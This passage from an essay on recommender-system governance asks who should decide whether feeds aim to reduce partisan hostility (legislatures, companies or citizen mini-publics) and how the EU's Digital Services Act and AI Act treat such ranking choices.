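An elected legislature has a better claim to choose, because it debates in public and voters can replace it. But its majority still benefits if the opposition's supporters calm down. Platforms also cross borders, so one country's law may affect debate in another. In the United States, a legislature might not be able to impose an aim on platforms. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that the Constitution protects platforms' choices about which posts to show, though it left open whether this covers feeds that only follow users'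 behaviour.

The remaining candidate is a panel of users. Ovadya and Thorburn describe "mini-publics", in which a randomly selected, broadly representative group discusses a question with the help of impartial facilitators. Ireland has used them on abortion and France on climate policy. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) supports this kind of approach, arguing that building recommender systems for social good requires a judgement about what is good, so designers should give up some of their power to the people affected.

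Panel members don't have shares to protect or elections to win. They can also hear from people whose anger a ranking would hide, and whom a survey of average users would miss. But whoever writes the question strongly influences the answer, and a company can ignore a recommendation it dislikes. The panel is also unelected, so its authority depends on others agreeing to respect it.

In the most defensible arrangement, legislatures would forbid partisan aims and require companies to publish the aims they pursue. Panels would choose the aim of the default feed within those limits, companies would build it, and outside auditors would check the results. A decision to lower hostility would expire after a few years unless a new panel renewed it, because the case for it depends on the state of politics at the time.

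Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team have found a way to avoid most of these difficulties for now. They are building open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose to subscribe to such feeds. The drawback is that people who choose a less hostile feed are probably not the most hostile people.

### What European law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act lets companies choose what their recommender systems aim for but requires them to look for certain harms. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess "systemic risks" every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and people's mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable and proportionate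 steps to reduce the risks, which can include changing how they rank content.

A ranking that made partisan hostility worse could therefore count as a risk, and one that reduced it could count as a remedy. But the law does not define harm to civic discourse or mention affective polarization. It also doesn't require companies to measure users' opinions or get their consent to a remedy. It does require companies to consider freedom of expression, so a platform that ranked angry posts about police violence lower would have to examine the effect on legitimate protest.

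The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, its Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company cannot escape it just by saying it meant no harm.

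These conditions exclude most of what feeds do to opinions. A person who gradually comes to dislike a party may not have made any decision, and a voter who changes sides has not obviously suffered significant harm. Selecting visible posts is not subliminal in the ordinary sense, even if nobody notices the selection. A secret campaign that used false information about polling places to keep one group from voting would meet the conditions much more clearly.

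The Act also places stricter duties on AI systems intended to influence elections or votes. A ranking meant only to make partisans less hostile would probably fall outside that category. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed extending the stricter duties to the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, whatever their purpose, but the final law does not include this.
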